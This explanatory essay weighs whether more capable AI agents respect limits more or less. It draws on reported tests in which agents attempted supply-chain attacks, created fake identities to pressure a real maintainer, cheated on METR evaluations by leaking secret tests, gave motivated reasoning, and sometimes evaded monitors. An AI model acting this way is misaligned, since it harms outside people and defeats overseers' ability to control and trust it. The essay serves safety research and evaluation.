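More capable models may follow limits better because they understand them better. A weaker model may forget a rule halfway through a long task or fail to see that it applies. In the airline tests by Hong and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 broke rules much less often than GPT-4o.

The obstacle hypothesis takes the opposite view. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an agent that keeps looking for ways past obstacles completes more tasks. Such an agent may treat a limit as one more obstacle, and a more capable one will find more ways around it.

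The chance that a model oversteps in a given run is the product of two other chances:

P(overstep) = a × w

The rate at which a model oversteps a limit is a × w, where a is the chance that it is able to get past the limit and w is the chance that it does so if able. Greater skill tends to raise a. The compliance hypothesis predicts that w falls as skill rises, and the obstacle hypothesis predicts that w rises with skill. If a rises from 10 to 40 percent, w has to fall to a quarter of its old value to keep the rate constant. Most tests measure only the rate, so a higher rate could come from a higher w or only from a higher a.

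### AISI's agents on the real internet

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks. It left the internet connected so the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

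Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 that it took part in, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, out of 35. The remaining five models did nothing similar in 44 runs. Mythos 5 was among the most capable models available, but its high count is weaker evidence for the obstacle hypothesis than it seems, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

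The instructions also left room for misunderstanding. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, but included no rules on how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed, so flawed prompts don't fully explain the behavior.

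AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends) needed to be told not to deceive strangers. It had accepted the risk of an open connection with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In effect, AISI was relying on w being low, though nobody had measured it.

### Measuring it in a simulation

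AISI's researchers then built a simulation to find out how common the behaviour was (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). They gave models challenges such as reading a protected file, along with a list of the networks the models were allowed to attack. The public internet wasn't on the list, although the model's machine seemed to be connected to it. Each run began with a summary of many failed attempts. Another language model made up the response to every command, so nothing the models did had real effects.

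The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the target will later install. The models attempted these attacks without anyone suggesting them. A model typically picked an outside software project, wrote the malicious code, created a fake identity, tried to win over the person who reviews changes, and then tried to deliver the code.

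With the cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates are lower bounds for the test, because some runs ended while the model was stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA. The classifiers in the product OpenAI sells would probably have blocked much of this activity, so the rates don't estimate how often that product would complete an attack.

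*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later reported results for eight models on 100 such scenarios. The table lists each company's models from oldest to newest.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
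| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two companies' results support opposite hypotheses. OpenAI's models attacked more often with each generation. The attack rate of Anthropic's models jumped from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero, though the figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

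The last column helps separate a from w. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers, such as an account it couldn't create, so its zero may reflect a lack of ability as much as restraint. Sol and Astra could in principle be equally willing to attack and still produce the different rates in the first version of the test. With w at one in three for both models, Sol would attack in 6.3 percent of runs if it were able to in 19 percent, and Astra in 29.2 percent if it were able to in 88 percent. But when Sol held back, it mostly cited scope or harm, which suggests that ability doesn't explain the whole difference. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model's written reasoning may not show the real cause of its behaviour.

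### Does it help to spell out the limit?

Souly and colleagues also took the ten scenarios in which Astra had overstepped most often in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, but with so few runs, the true rate with the added sentence could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent.

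Without the extra sentence, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 percent of runs on these scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An operator would normally welcome such a question, but here an automated reply always told the model to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. If the shop tells its refund agent to ask before doing anything unusual, the shop should make sure that a person can refuse and that the software blocks the action until someone answers.

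### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

The compliance hypothesis assumes that a model that understands a limit is more likely to keep to it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the July incident in a simulation. They stopped Mythos 5's transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code, then edited the model's summary of its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the situation.

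With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Sol and GPT-5.5 also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

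So a model can understand a limit well enough to explain it and still overstep it. In both experiments, an explicit prohibition had a strong effect. The 16 facts had no effect on Mythos 5, although a person would have inferred the prohibition from them. The shop shouldn't expect its agent to work out from the refund cap that it mustn't send free replacements instead. It should prohibit that explicitly, although it can prohibit only the workarounds it has thought of.

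Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer of these reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

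Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured conclusions that help a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports them, a view close to the obstacle hypothesis. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, monitoring also becomes harder. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident because the model's reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

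### Cheating and performance targets

A model that breaks a test's rules to get a higher score is also overstepping a limit. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In June, it detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

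This made Sol's ability very hard to measure. METR's estimate of its 50 percent time horizon depends on what happens to the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. This affects both hypotheses, because each relates a model's capability to its compliance, and here the capability estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on how non-compliance is treated. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed trait of the model either. Sol was not an isolated case; in July, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

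The refund agent is more likely to face pressure from a performance target than from an impossible hacking problem. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) presents ODCV-Bench, a test with 40 scenarios in which an agent might break a constraint to meet a target. Four judges assessed the behaviour of 12 models and agreed fairly well.

Some models were far safer than others, but newer generations were not consistently better or worse than older ones. If capability is the main influence, neither hypothesis predicts this pattern. Agents that misbehaved under pressure could also recognise afterwards that their behaviour was misaligned, much like the models in AISI's replay. The shop might create this kind of pressure if it scored its agent on the share of customers who leave satisfied.

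### Tests on which the newer model does better

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains stronger evidence for the compliance hypothesis. OpenAI ran Sol and Astra, without their usual safeguards, on the same new tests. The last row of the table adds AISI's first result for comparison.

| Situation | What counts as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked an action | Retrying it or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
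| The agent meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" error | Looking for another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking problem, with an easier prize hidden in the test equipment | Attacking the test equipment | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board full of improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office software, with ambiguous tasks | Causing an unauthorised or harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
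| The same, with a policy on when to ask the user first | Causing an unauthorised or harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| AISI's simulated hacking challenges | Trying to deliver malicious code | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra, the more capable model, did better than Sol on all of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra's training had finished, so the improvement on those tests can't come from training on them. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

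The test in the third row followed the Hugging Face incident, which involved hard problems from the same benchmark. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to match the test, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra left the hidden prize alone and solved the real problem 1.3 percent of the time. It usually accepted failure, as the shop would want its agent to do after running out of refunds.

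The gains were smaller in ordinary office work. Under the default confirmation policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell only from 7.4 to 4.3 percent. Written policy alone also cut the overall rate for Sol, the older model, from 18.8 to 8.0 percent.

### Whose instructions count?

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and a model should not obey commands it merely finds in an email or on a web page. OpenAI trains the model against an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions, and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks.

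Astra withstood 99.99 percent of OpenAI's test attacks in which a user tried to override higher-ranking instructions. Against malicious instructions hidden in outside content, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 480. Attackers who keep trying still succeed more often. Gray Swan, which tests models against such attacks, estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5 percent of scenarios with Astra and 27.0 percent with Sol.

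This training would help the shop, because a customer will eventually tell the refund agent to ignore its limit. It would help less in the case of the customer with the torn coat, who hasn't asked the agent to break any rule. The pressure there comes from the job the shop gave the agent, and Astra faced the same kind of pressure in AISI's simulation. A model can rank everyone's instructions correctly and still exceed its limits on behalf of the person it ranks highest.

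### Why did GPT-6 Astra do so badly on AISI's test?

Astra may have attacked because it noticed that AISI's environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89 percent of runs, Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for Sol. If so, AISI's test overestimates how often Astra would attack real people.

Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may have contributed, but still find the behaviour concerning. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also made mistakes about the evidence, once concluding that a file's fingerprint was suspect because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake is safe only if it identifies them correctly, and Mythos 5 failed to do so in July.

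The difference may also come from training that corrected particular failures. Some of the biggest improvements on OpenAI's tests were in situations that resembled the Hugging Face incident, while AISI tested a different temptation. This doesn't explain all the results, because Astra also improved on tests that OpenAI built after training. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody has yet run the comparison that would separate them.

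Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of AISI's runs. Newer Anthropic models, which hardly ever attacked, considered this much more often. Opus 5.5 didn't attack in any of its 300 runs. By the rule of three, this supports an attack rate below 1 in 100 on scenarios like these, but only if the model would behave the same way when it didn't suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the newer models' improvement to better alignment.

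Before any of the newer models came out, METR found Sol's fairly open misbehaviour slightly reassuring, because OpenAI had been able to detect it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would wonder whether they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has since reported that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers ask it to. This doesn't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary use, but it makes a clean record somewhat less convincing.

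### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product in October 2026, but cancelled after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for accurately telling users what work it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

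The decision is evidence that respect for limits doesn't automatically improve with each new model. But it doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra. The company had just dealt with several incidents and may have raised its standard, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have fallen short even if it did better than its predecessor.

### Has anyone isolated capability?

None of these studies isolates the effect of capability on willingness to overstep. Successive models differ in training as well as skill, and training can have a large effect. Mythos 5.1 is the direct successor to Mythos 5 and is presumably at least as capable, yet its rate of attempted attacks was 200 times lower. Some of the drop may come from the model recognising the test, but a loss of ability is very unlikely to explain it. Capability alone therefore can't determine how often a model oversteps.

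Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family may offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since they are likely to have more in common than models from different generations. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers used here as a rough measure of ability, Luna scored 55.7, Terra 57.7 and Sol 60.5. Their rates of harmful or unauthorised outcomes in office software were 19.7, 13.5 and 18.8 percent without the confirmation policy, and 7.2, 5.7 and 8.0 percent with it. Terra, the middle scorer, had the lowest rate in both cases, which supports neither hypothesis. Three models are too few to reveal a trend, and they may also differ in training.

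A proper study would compare models that differ only in size or computing power and share the same data and training methods, including training in how to treat limits. The researchers would also have to match the difficulty of the tasks to each model, because on identical problems the weaker models would run out of legitimate options sooner and have more reason to break the limits. For each model, they could choose problems it solves, say, one time in ten.

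They would also have to measure a separately, which they could do by running each scenario both with the shortcut permitted and with it forbidden. Suppose a small model takes the shortcut in 20 percent of runs when it is permitted and 5 percent when it is forbidden, while a large model takes it in 80 percent and 12 percent respectively. If we assume that a model takes a permitted shortcut whenever it can, dividing the forbidden rate by the permitted rate gives a rough estimate of w, which is 25 percent for the small model and 15 percent for the large one. The large model would then overstep more than twice as often as the small one, despite being less willing to.

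The researchers would need about 1,100 independent runs per model to distinguish reliably between overstepping rates of 2 and 4 percent. They would also need several such families, ideally from different companies, because even thousands of runs on one family would show only the results of one way of training. And they would have to check whether the larger models recognised the tests more often, because that alone could make w fall.

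Only a developer could afford to train such families, but an operator can use part of the method. The shop could run its refund agent on a copy of its systems, with the day's refunds used up and deserving customers still waiting. The instructions would allow free replacements in half the runs and forbid them in the other half. If the agent rarely sends a replacement even when allowed to, its compliance when replacements are forbidden shows very little about its willingness to respect the limit.
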